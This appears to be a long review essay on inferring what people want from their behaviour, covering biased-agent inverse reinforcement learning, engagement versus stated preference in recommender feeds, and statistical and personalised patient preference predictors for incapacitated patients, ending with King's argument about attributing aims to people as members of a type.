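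In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues start from the assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. This fits the guest with the crisps, but it is less obviously right for someone who plans every evening around self-improvement and is happiest when she forgets to. Nothing in her viewing record could confirm the assumption.

### Doughnuts and a long detour

The two-selves model predicts a person's behaviour from her wants, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses her behaviour to infer the rewards she seems to be pursuing. Most versions of inverse reinforcement learning assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that many lapses are systematic. If someone smokes every day but wishes she could quit, a method that allows only for random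 slips will infer that she wants to smoke.

The simulated person has a weakness called hyperbolic discounting. A reward *d* steps away feels worth only 1/(1 + kd) of its real value, where *k* measures impatience. Someone like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then change her mind on day 30 and take the $100.

Suppose Alice values a doughnut at 20 and lunch at a vegetarian café at 30, and *k* is 1. When she sets out, the doughnut shop is six steps away and the café eight. The doughnut feels worth 20/7, or about 2.9, and the lunch 30/9, or about 3.3, so she heads for the café. Her route passes the doughnut shop. When she is one step from its door and three from the café, the doughnut feels worth 10 and the lunch 7.5, and she goes in. Beth has the same tastes and the same weakness, but she foresees that she would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

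To work backwards, the program considers many possible people, each with a different combination of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness. It calculates how likely each of them would have been to act as the observed person did, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

In one test, a character eats at the doughnut shop twice and takes the long detour to the café once. The program gives a 59% probability that the character prefers the café, even though a simple count favours doughnuts, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. A version that doesn't account for temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as a mistake.

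Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% thought the character preferred the café. With a margin of error of seven points, that result is hardly distinguishable from a coin toss, though Evans and colleagues present it as agreement with the program. What people already know seems to matter a great deal. In another experiment, 120 people first saw the character go to the café on two earlier occasions, then rated temptation as the best explanation of what happened next. People without that background more often suggested an ordinary preference or a mistaken belief, for example that the character did not know a nearer doughnut shop was open.

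### One late episode, several explanations

The film newcomer starts another episode at eleven at night. She may prefer watching to sleeping, or she may prefer sleep but give in to whatever is on the screen when she is tired. Both explanations predict the same click, even if she repeats it every night. The service should have the next episode ready if the first explanation is right, but offer to stop if the second is.

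Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which specifies how much she wants each thing, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her good sense and biases. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. This holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer won't resolve the ambiguity.

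Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that no policy is safe if behaviour is the only guide to what a person wants. Whatever a service does, some set of wants that fits the person's behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring wants from behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the wants together. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. In one, the newcomer wants nothing and acts out of habit. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. If the true account is that she values rest and usually plans well, an account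 in which she hates rest and reliably chooses what she hates is about as simple and fits just as well.

A realistic account is likely to be longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They also note that the length of a program depends on the programming language, so a perverse enough language could make the true account the shortest.

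What they call a normative assumption rules out the absurd accounts. This is a belief about what people tend to want or what counts as choosing sensibly. Everyone assumes that the film newcomer isn't spending her evenings on things she hates, but nobody learned this by watching her. The methods described so far all rely on such assumptions. Evans and colleagues assume that lapses take the form of impatience or ignorance, and Goldin and Reck assume that consistent choosers prefer what they choose.

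Given an assumption about how people act on their wants, the right data can separate the explanations. Suppose a service starts with even odds that the newcomer wants her late episodes or regrets them, and one morning she switches off autoplay. If 10% of contented late viewers and 60% of regretful ones would do this, the odds that she regrets them are now six to one, or about 86%. A hundred more late nights would not have changed the odds, because they are equally likely under both explanations. But the 10% and 60% depend on the assumption that people act on their real wants in the morning, and someone who thought people were more honest with themselves at night would choose different numbers.

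Every real system starts with assumptions, so the theorem is less damaging in practice than it sounds. But it does mean that two services with identical data could make opposite recommendations because they define a lapse differently, and more data of the same kind would not show which was right.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) also measured the gap between use and satisfaction in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.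 Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Participants preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological feed only slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The algorithm also selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile towards political opponents (by 0.24), and participants felt worse about their opponents after reading its selection.

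Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person had most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. They contrast this with work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group and that ranking by stated preference reduced this. People may endorse their political partisanship on reflection, in which case a system that served only their reflective preferences would preserve it. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced the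 hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study also captured feeds at only one moment, so it provides little evidence about lasting effects. Separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which followed people for up to three months, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between parties. Survey answers also don't measure benefit, since someone can want to see fewer political tweets and still be better off for having read them.

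Personalised ranking can serve people well in other settings. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalised rankings gave consumers substantial but uneven gains compared with showing everyone the same bestsellers. They measured consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. Economists usually estimate that worth from people's choices. This finding and the earlier one can both be true, because the earlier one compares what people chose with what they said, while this one uses choices to measure the benefit.

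### Is there a theory behind it?

Researchers usually describe a recommender as a system that estimates people's preferences and uses them to find good items. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) point out that this description also serves as a justification, because it implies that recommenders make people better off by satisfying their preferences. Supporting that claim requires an account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and they argue that most researchers have no coherent one. They think the field relies instead on old economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since discredited.

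The late episode shows why the account matters. The newcomer's inclination at eleven o'clock is easy to infer from her clicks, but satisfying it may do her no good, and the clicks are only indirect evidence of her considered preference. A researcher who calls both "preferences" can show that a system predicts her inclination and then claim that it serves her considered preference.

One reply is that some researchers do supply the missing account. Kleinberg and colleagues define benefit separately from use and say whose preferences count. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes using information about prices to maximise users' welfare instead of their clicks. These exceptions are consistent with Khosrowi and Beck's claim that most of the field lacks a theory, and they have gaps of their own. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective self is right. The price-based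 method relies on the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to pick a documentary or a comedy, and the service adds a second, nearly identical comedy. The axiom implies that she will pick the documentary a third of the time, but she would probably still pick it about half the time. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* acknowledges that the axiom can fail. Even where it holds, it describes how people choose, and connecting their choices to their welfare would require a further argument.

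A more practical reply is that recommenders can do good without a theory. Almost anyone would prefer Netflix's suggestions to a random selection from its catalogue, so whatever the system infers from clicks must be related to something people value. This seems right, but doing better than a random selection is a low bar. In the table above, the moreish service still gives its user a benefit of 1, so she would rather have it than nothing, and she would never learn that the plainer version would give her 4.

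A service can't avoid the question by leaving it to its users. A collaborative system is already a kind of voting system, since it combines many people's clicks, upvotes and viewing times to decide what someone else sees. But as Stray and colleagues point out, somebody still has to decide what people vote on, and no voting procedure removes the designer's responsibility for such choices. Counting minutes watched as votes, for example, gives more weight to people's impulses.

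Khosrowi and Beck correctly identify what is missing, but they don't show that recommendations generally harm people. Their criticism matters most for large choices such as the career newcomer's. Designers who build a tool that treats her present inclinations, her considered preference and her good as the same thing have chosen one of them without saying so.

### Asking people

If behaviour is ambiguous, the obvious remedy is to ask people what they want. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argue that recommender engineers relied too heavily on what users do and should listen more to what they say. Engineers had good reason to rely on behaviour, since behavioural data are plentiful, few people fill in surveys, and clicks predict further clicks very well. But Ekstrand and Willemsen recall a speech in which Neil Hunt, then a Netflix executive, acknowledged that the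 company could not tell from its main measure, whether people watched, which viewers got value from the service and which were addicted to it.

When someone says one thing and does another, Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possibilities. She may not understand her own desires, in which case her behaviour is the better guide to them. Or she may be dissatisfied with her behaviour, in which case recommendations based on it will reinforce something she wants to change. Either could be true of a viewer who saves documentaries but watches sitcoms. The two cases call for opposite responses, and a service can't tell them apart from the mismatch alone.

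Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest asking users about the preference itself. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. They call enjoying sitcoms a "righteous pleasure" for someone who is happy to enjoy them and a "guilty pleasure" for someone who wishes she did not. A service could tell a user that she seems to like musicals from the 1970s and ask whether that is right. If she says no, it can treat that viewing as an anomaly. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, which would make one answer useful for longer. For a new user, this would be an easy way to check a guess based on other people's behaviour before the service builds on it.

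*Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. It warns that a system built on engagement may leave people little chance to consider which wants they want to have. But what people want to want can also mislead them. Someone may wish she liked opera only because her friends do. For a hedonist, a guilty pleasure is still good for the person who enjoys it, and the guilt counts against it only to the extent that it feels bad.

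Answering a question is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it. A service has to assume that people's answers are roughly true, even though those answers can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Still, most of us rely on this assumption every day, and it is easier to defend than the assumption that people want whatever they click on.

Surveys can also reveal what kind of content a service has, even if too few people respond for the service to personalise recommendations. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they meant to stay and comparing this with how long they stayed. In the moreish version of the earlier example, people want two items and watch five. The three extra items equal p/(1 − p), so *p* must be 0.75, which the platform could not have learned from its viewing figures alone. It could also ask people how satisfied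 they were after each session. If the answers matched the benefits in the model, people who stopped after three items would report an average gain of about 2.2, and those who watched ten would report an average loss of about 1.5. If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, the platform should suspect that people find it hard to stop.

Making the reduction of regretted time the only goal would be a mistake, though, because a service could eliminate regretted time by being so dull that nobody used it.

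Once a person has named a goal, a recommender can also help with the lapses that keep her from it. Ekstrand and Willemsen describe an energy-saving recommender, built by Starke and colleagues, that ranks measures by difficulty, from switching off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine. It can then suggest steps that a particular user is likely to manage. Her past behaviour still matters as evidence of what she finds difficult.

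### Users who steer

People also try to correct a system by changing what they click on. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates what this requires of them. In the model, a person's reflective self decides whether to accept a suggestion, but their impulsive self decides how long to continue, and the algorithm is designed to keep people listening or watching for as long as possible.

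Suppose a woman opens a music service at work and wants something calm. She also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She listens to ten songs on average when she accepts a suggestion of the singer, and four when she accepts calm music. The service will favour the singer unless she accepts those suggestions less than 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 10 is 4. She therefore has to keep refusing music she enjoys to get the calm music she wants.

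Each time she refuses, she gives up something now for a benefit that comes only later. Shirali proves that the effort is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Those who don't will end up with what suits the algorithm. Users may have to look a long way ahead, and other people's tastes can make it even further. If many listeners really do want the singer, the service will start by treating a newcomer as one of them, and a newcomer who isn't will have to work harder to show it.

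A small design change could help a lot. If the service offers a button that only records that the user doesn't want this sort of thing, she can say so without giving up the song. Pressing it has to take a little effort, so that people do it only when they mean it. This result is theoretical and assumes that the algorithm responds perfectly to its users' strategies, though Shirali cites earlier experiments in which people did act strategically towards recommenders.

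Even with such a button, steering takes many rounds, which the career newcomer will never have.

### Regret as the user's own loss

Engineers who design recommenders often use the word "regret" for what a platform loses while it is still learning which suggestions work. Uğurel and Yabe use it for what a user loses by following a suggestion. They study recommendations of places to go. Someone who crosses town for a famous restaurant and is disappointed has lost the evening, and might have been happier at a nearby café. Uğurel and Yabe define the net value of an outing as its enjoyment minus the time and money spent getting there. Ranking systems tend to estimate the enjoyment but neglect the time and money.

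They propose two tests that a service could apply before making a suggestion. The first allows a suggestion only if the outing is likely enough to be worth the trip. The second allows it only if the user's expected regret is small enough. If no option passes, the service makes no suggestion and leaves the choice to the user. The tests can give different results, because a restaurant may be worth the trip and still be worse than the café.

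Their definition of regret needs some care. In words, Uğurel and Yabe compare the suggestion with the best option that the user would have found on her own. Their formula compares it with the best of all available options:

R<sub>k</sub> = max<sub>j</sub> U<sub>j</sub> − U<sub>k</sub>

where U<sub>k</sub> is the net value of the suggested outing and the maximum covers every outing on offer. The difference matters most for newcomers. Suppose a user's own choice, the café, is worth 4 to her. The service also has two places she has never heard of, and it knows that one would be worth 8 to her and the other 5, but can't tell which is which. If it picks one at random, she can expect 6.5, a gain of 2.5 over the café. By the formula, however, her expected regret is 8 − 6.5, or 1.5. If the service tolerates a regret of only 1, it will stay silent and she will go to the café, although either suggestion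 would have been an improvement. The less a service knows about someone, the more often the formula would silence it in this way. The definition in words avoids the problem.

But applying that definition requires knowing what the user would have done without the service, and how that would have turned out. Uğurel and Yabe accept that nobody can observe this in reality, and they test their rules on simulated travellers, choosing for themselves how much each outing is worth to each traveller. A real service would have to estimate those values, and if it did so from past visits, it would again have to separate its users' wants from their habits.

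The same measure could apply to careers, with years of training in place of the journey. A tool assessing medicine for the career newcomer would compare it with whatever she would otherwise have gone into, not with the best occupation open to her. It can't infer that alternative from two lines of biography, but it can ask her what she would apply for next month if she got no advice.

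## Predicting what a person who cannot be asked would have wanted

A careers service can settle many doubts about its newcomer by asking her another question, but hospitals often can't ask the patient. Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that when key decisions come up, between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make them.

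*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes one such patient, a 26-year-old woman called S. Her heart stopped at home, and the lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

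In many places, whoever decides for S has to use substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question and a moral claim. The factual question is what S would have decided in these circumstances if she had the capacity. The moral claim is that doctors should follow that decision out of respect for the autonomy she used to have. Substituted judgement applies only when S has left no usable instructions. If nobody knows anything about her values either, doctors and relatives fall back on what would benefit her most.

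So a predictor for S has to give the answer she would have given to one question. It doesn't have to work out what is good for her, but she can't correct it if it gets her answer wrong.

### How often relatives are right

Researchers can't check a relative's prediction against an unconscious patient's wishes, so they study people who can still answer. They describe an imaginary illness, ask each person which treatments they would want, and separately ask a relative to predict the answers. In one scenario, the person has been in a coma for months after a stroke, breathes through a machine and will probably never wake. The person says whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stops, and the relative predicts that answer.

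Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies and report the results in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people (usually relatives) who would decide for the patients. Across 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin the law would have appointed.

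Talking about treatment beforehand did not help in those studies either, and *I Wish I Knew* reaches much the same conclusion about couples. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review with a median agreement rate of 71%, includes a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with 29% higher accuracy.

Percentages like these can make relatives look better informed than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs who considered treatments for a stroke. Relatives predicted 76.5% of the choices correctly, but most patients wanted the same thing, so a guesser who knew nothing about the individual could do even better:

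| Choice | Relatives correct | Guessing the commonest answer | Patients with the rarer wish whom relatives identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Joining a standard trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

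Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and 97.5% of relatives predicted that their patient would want it. If each relative's prediction were matched with a randomly chosen patient, the two would still agree about 95.1% of the time. The observed agreement was 96%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. On a fourth choice, about joining a different kind of trial, patients were more evenly divided and kappa was −0.02.

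### What similar patients want

If relatives mostly know what people in general want, a table of those preferences might replace them. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very crude rule which predicts that a patient, whoever they are, wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward, and otherwise does not. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives were right 78.4% of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, since relatives were right only 68% of the time overall. The comparison also required some interpretation, because many scenarios described the patient's chances only in words such as "unlikely".

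Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, examine whether a fuller version, the patient preference predictor, is feasible. It uses a large survey in which people report characteristics such as age, sex, education and religion, their general attitudes and relevant experiences, and which treatments they would want in a range of hypothetical illnesses. A statistical model learns which characteristics go with which preferences. When a patient loses capacity, a doctor enters the patient's characteristics and condition, and the model estimates the probability that the patient would want a given treatment. If 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease, the model would give this patient about a 90% chance of refusing. Porat and Strahilevitz's plan is similar, setting people's defaults from the choices of well-informed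 guinea pigs.

Funer and Hempeler list three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the prediction. Relatives and doctors could simply discuss it. They could also treat it as a "weak default" and follow it unless a relative objects, or as a "strong default" and follow it unless there is compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

A predictor of this kind is consistently wrong about people whose preferences differ from the majority's. In one survey of 1,311 American adults, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that stops treatment for everyone in that condition would be wrong for all of the remaining quarter. Adding age or religion to the predictor helps only to the extent that these characteristics identify the people who disagree. Relatives could in principle do better because they know the individual, but in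 the stroke study they recognised only 12 of the 67 unusual wishes in the table.

### What the patient left behind

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor, which they call the P4, to catch such exceptions. It would be a language model that imitates one patient. They list several possible sources of data:

- the patient's own writing, such as emails, blog posts and social media posts, along with past treatment decisions from medical records
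- answers that the patient gave, while still competent, to questions about imaginary illnesses
- choices in specially designed experiments that make people trade one value against another, such as a longer life against independence
- answers from relatives and friends about what the patient would want

Engineers would fine-tune an existing model on this material, which means training it further so that its answers reflect the new text while it keeps its general language ability. They could give medical records more weight than shopping history by training the model on the records more times. They could also start with a model already trained on a population survey, which would combine the two kinds of predictor.

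Besides the treatment the patient would want, the model would predict how the patient would want others to make the decision, such as how much say the family should have, and how certain the patient would be about each preference. For S, it might predict that she would want the feeding to continue even though most women her age would not.

Earp and colleagues argue that the personalised predictor, given enough data, would not require S to resemble anyone else. This seems too strong. To infer a view about tube feeding from an old email, a language model relies on patterns it learned from an enormous amount of other people's writing. Only tests can show how much its predictions depend on S and how much on patterns in people generally.

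### Tests on medical choices

The first machine-learning predictor came from a team that included two critics of the personalised version, Starke and Jox. According to the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the team used survey data from 1,811 people representative of the Swiss population to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the person's own partner, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. The significance of that figure depends on how divided the respondents were, because if 70% of them wanted resuscitation, a doctor could do as well by assuming that everyone does.

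Language models did poorly at predicting a related kind of choice, which patient should receive a kidney. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving them 20 of a person's decisions barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network, fitted separately for each person to the same 20 decisions, reached about 82% accuracy, or 76% when people could also be undecided. So the 20 decisions contained plenty of information about the person that the language models failed to use.

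The highest figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, comes from the personalised predictor's own developers, in NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. The prototype learns what matters to people by taking them through structured scenarios. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants or compare the prototype with relatives. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the same group acknowledges that nobody has yet formally tested a full version.

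### Simulating named people

Larger studies outside medicine show more clearly what personal data add. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, simulated 1,784 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They gave a language model a person's answers, then asked both the person and the simulation new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. To score accuracy, they divided the gap between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from one. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

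| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's own guess) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Simulations based on a person's 500 answers scored no higher on accuracy than simulations based on 14 demographic facts. Correlation is more informative, because it measures whether people who give higher answers than others also have simulations that give higher answers. The personal data improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

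Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) got much better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the paper's current version, an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. The researchers excluded questions that overlapped with the data.

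| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People are not fully consistent in their own answers, so 79.5% is a more sensible target than 100%. Adding interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between the model's accuracy with demographic facts alone and that target. With demographic facts alone, the model mostly gave a generic answer. It agreed with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the actual person only 61% of the time. With the interview and survey added, it agreed with the simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

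The two-hour interview was longer than necessary. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But predictions from a short self-description were no more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The career newcomer has given her advice tool only a few sentences about herself, so its predictions may be no better.

The two studies may differ so much because Park and colleagues used a newer model and mostly predicted the sort of opinions and circumstances that come up when people talk about their lives. Peng and colleagues used new experiments on subjects as varied as luxury goods and hiring algorithms. Park and colleagues also found no benefit in games where participants divided real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 with both the interview and the survey, and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting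 the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. A decision about tube feeding partly resembles an opinion about religion or family, but it is also a choice with consequences, and nobody knows which of these results would hold for it.

Researchers can ask people what they think in interviews and surveys, but a hospital may have only a patient's old emails and posts. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models that had to infer personality from a person's text often gave estimates close to the population average. Their average error could still be low, since most people are near the average. GPT-4 did better for some traits, but the result suggests that a personalised predictor could look accurate overall and still be wrong about the unusual patients who are the main reason for building it.

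### Whose reasons?

Some philosophers would object even to an accurate predictor. The strictest version of this objection holds that a decision for S should draw only on reasons, values and evidence she would have used herself. She is unlikely to have decided about her own feeding tube by looking up what other women of 26 wanted. Owen King draws a closely related distinction between statistical and individual grounds for ascribing an aim to someone.

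Earp and colleagues reply that this holds a machine to a stricter standard than we apply to relatives. Suppose S's husband remembers her saying that she would refuse treatment in such a state, but doesn't know why. Few people would think he failed to respect her by reporting it. This is a good defence of a predictor that uses S's own words, but a weaker one of a predictor that uses only the survey, because the husband's evidence came from her. A husband with no such memory has to guess from what he thinks people generally want, or from what he would want himself, and a survey is at least a better sample.

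The personalised predictor could still rely on the views of people in general. Starke and Jox warn that a fine-tuned model may fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem that engineers can address by adjusting how strongly the new material changes the model. Peng and colleagues' results show that the problem is real, and Park and colleagues' results show that good enough data can reduce it.

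A language model can also give reasons for its prediction. Earp and colleagues imagine one that cites an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. The model's stated reasons may not be what produced the prediction, but the family can find the email and judge whether he meant it.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises another objection, which applies to that example. If the patient's emails state a clear wish, searching them seems to be enough, and if they don't, it is hard to see what the model could learn from them. However, people's words can support an inference without stating the answer. In Park and colleagues' interviews, the transcript contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who says she is a full-time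 student probably has no supervisor at work. It is less clear whether S's emails would support a similar inference about artificial feeding.

### A correct guess and a decision

Funer and Hempeler think the debate about accuracy overlooks the part of autonomy that lies in making a choice oneself. They follow the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued in 1990 that an advance directive is both evidence of what a patient would choose and an act of will by which the patient settles the matter. Even if a prediction matches what S would have chosen, she has not made that choice.

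Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. But they want a predictor only where no adequate directive exists, and a relative's judgement isn't S's choice either. This reply is sound, but it doesn't answer Funer and Hempeler's practical point that money spent on predicting what people would have decided could instead help more of them decide in advance. The same software might do both. Other ethicists have suggested using a personalised predictor to fill in a draft directive, which the person would then correct and approve while still competent. This would take less effort than writing a directive from scratch, and the result would still be the person's own decision.

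Patients may also care about who decides and how. A patient might hate the idea of a computer reading her messages, or prefer her husband to choose even if he gets it wrong. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor or exclude certain data. They also cite evidence that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first once they know that relatives are often mistaken about their wishes.

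*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient who could not be asked. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should control how it is used. The other five would not use one, because they had decided based on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen. The 32% error rate in research on relatives may therefore overstate or understate the problem. For example, a relative may predict a wish correctly in a study but decide at the bedside not to follow it.

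### When the record is out of date

A person's old statements may also be a poor guide to what she would want now. S might have said at 20 that she would rather die than depend on others, and changed her mind by 26. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives also rely on old memories, and that directives may be many years old. They add that a predictor could include data from the patient's last few weeks, and they would let people exclude material that no longer represents them, such as posts from more than a decade ago.

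Healthy people of any age underestimate how happy they would be with an illness, and more recent data would not correct this mistake. Students in Walsh and Ayton's study expected to be less happy on dialysis than dialysis patients said they were. If healthy people refuse treatments partly because of this mistake, a predictor trained on their answers will predict refusal too. The usual test compares predictions with the answers of people who are imagining the illness, so a predictor could score 100% and still repeat the error for every patient.

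Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions with what they say shortly before losing it and, if they recover, afterwards. They admit that this can't fully solve the problem, since a patient who recovers may no longer want what she wanted before she fell ill. In the meantime, they recommend paying attention to whatever a patient can still express. A person with dementia may pull away from a needle or enjoy her meals, and her family will have to decide how much that should count against what she wrote ten years earlier.

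## The objection to being treated as one of a type

A hospital could correctly predict what S wanted and still upset her family if it did so by looking up what other 26-year-old women want. Better data would not remove this complaint, because it is about how the hospital reached its answer. In *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition*, King (2019) develops the complaint into an argument about collaborative filtering.

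### Three ways to get the same job

King's example is Celina, a new student who has applied for a part-time job at her university. The openings are selling branded merchandise at events, monitoring car parks, and doing clerical work in the philosophy department. She ends up selling merchandise, but this could happen in several ways. In one version, she gets a letter offering her the choice, talks to friends who enjoyed the sales job, and picks it herself. In another, she is travelling and can't be reached when the letter arrives, so her parents answer for her. They choose sales because they know that she thrives on new experiences and feels uncomfortable when she has to be assertive. In a third, an administrator sends no letter. He rules out the car parks because he thinks most women are not assertive enough, decides from her photograph that she is cheerful and attractive, and concludes that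 she would enjoy the attention at events.

In each case, Celina gets the job she would have chosen, but only the administrator seems to have done anything wrong. To show that the difference between him and her parents isn't accuracy, King changes the story so that they are all mistaken. Celina has become more assertive while travelling and would now love to monitor car parks. Her parents' mistake is understandable, but the administrator's reasoning looks as bad as before.

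The example mixes this objection with two others, because the administrator relies on a sexist stereotype and could have written to her. Suppose instead that he could not reach her and had good records showing that 80% of first-year students on her course preferred the sales job. Far fewer people would object, so much of our reaction to the original story probably comes from the stereotype and the failure to ask. Some unease may remain, and King tries to explain it in the rest of the argument.

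### Aims that nobody corrects

Part of the explanation is that people's aims are often vague. King imagines himself restless on a sunny Saturday, wanting only to do something outdoors. A friend proposes water skiing and he agrees at once. He reads about it, watches a video and gets excited, so he is disappointed when she suggests a hike instead half an hour later. If she had suggested the hike first, he would have been just as pleased.

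Suppose the friend had assumed from the start that he wanted to go water skiing. King would call her guess over-specific, meaning narrower than what he wanted, even though water skiing would have satisfied him. People usually correct a plainly wrong guess, but they have no reason to correct an over-specific one, so whoever made it sees no sign of error and counts it as a success.

Making the guess can then cause it to come true. People tend to stick to intentions they have formed, and psychologists have found that they commit more to specific goals than to vague ones. The career newcomer may want only to do something useful with her biology. If the tool suggests laboratory work, she may agree, apply for jobs, and within a month think of herself as someone who wants to work in a laboratory. If it had suggested teaching, she might have come to want that instead. King thinks this influence takes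 away little of a person's authority over her aims, since it fits what she already wanted, but it may settle those aims before she would have settled them herself.

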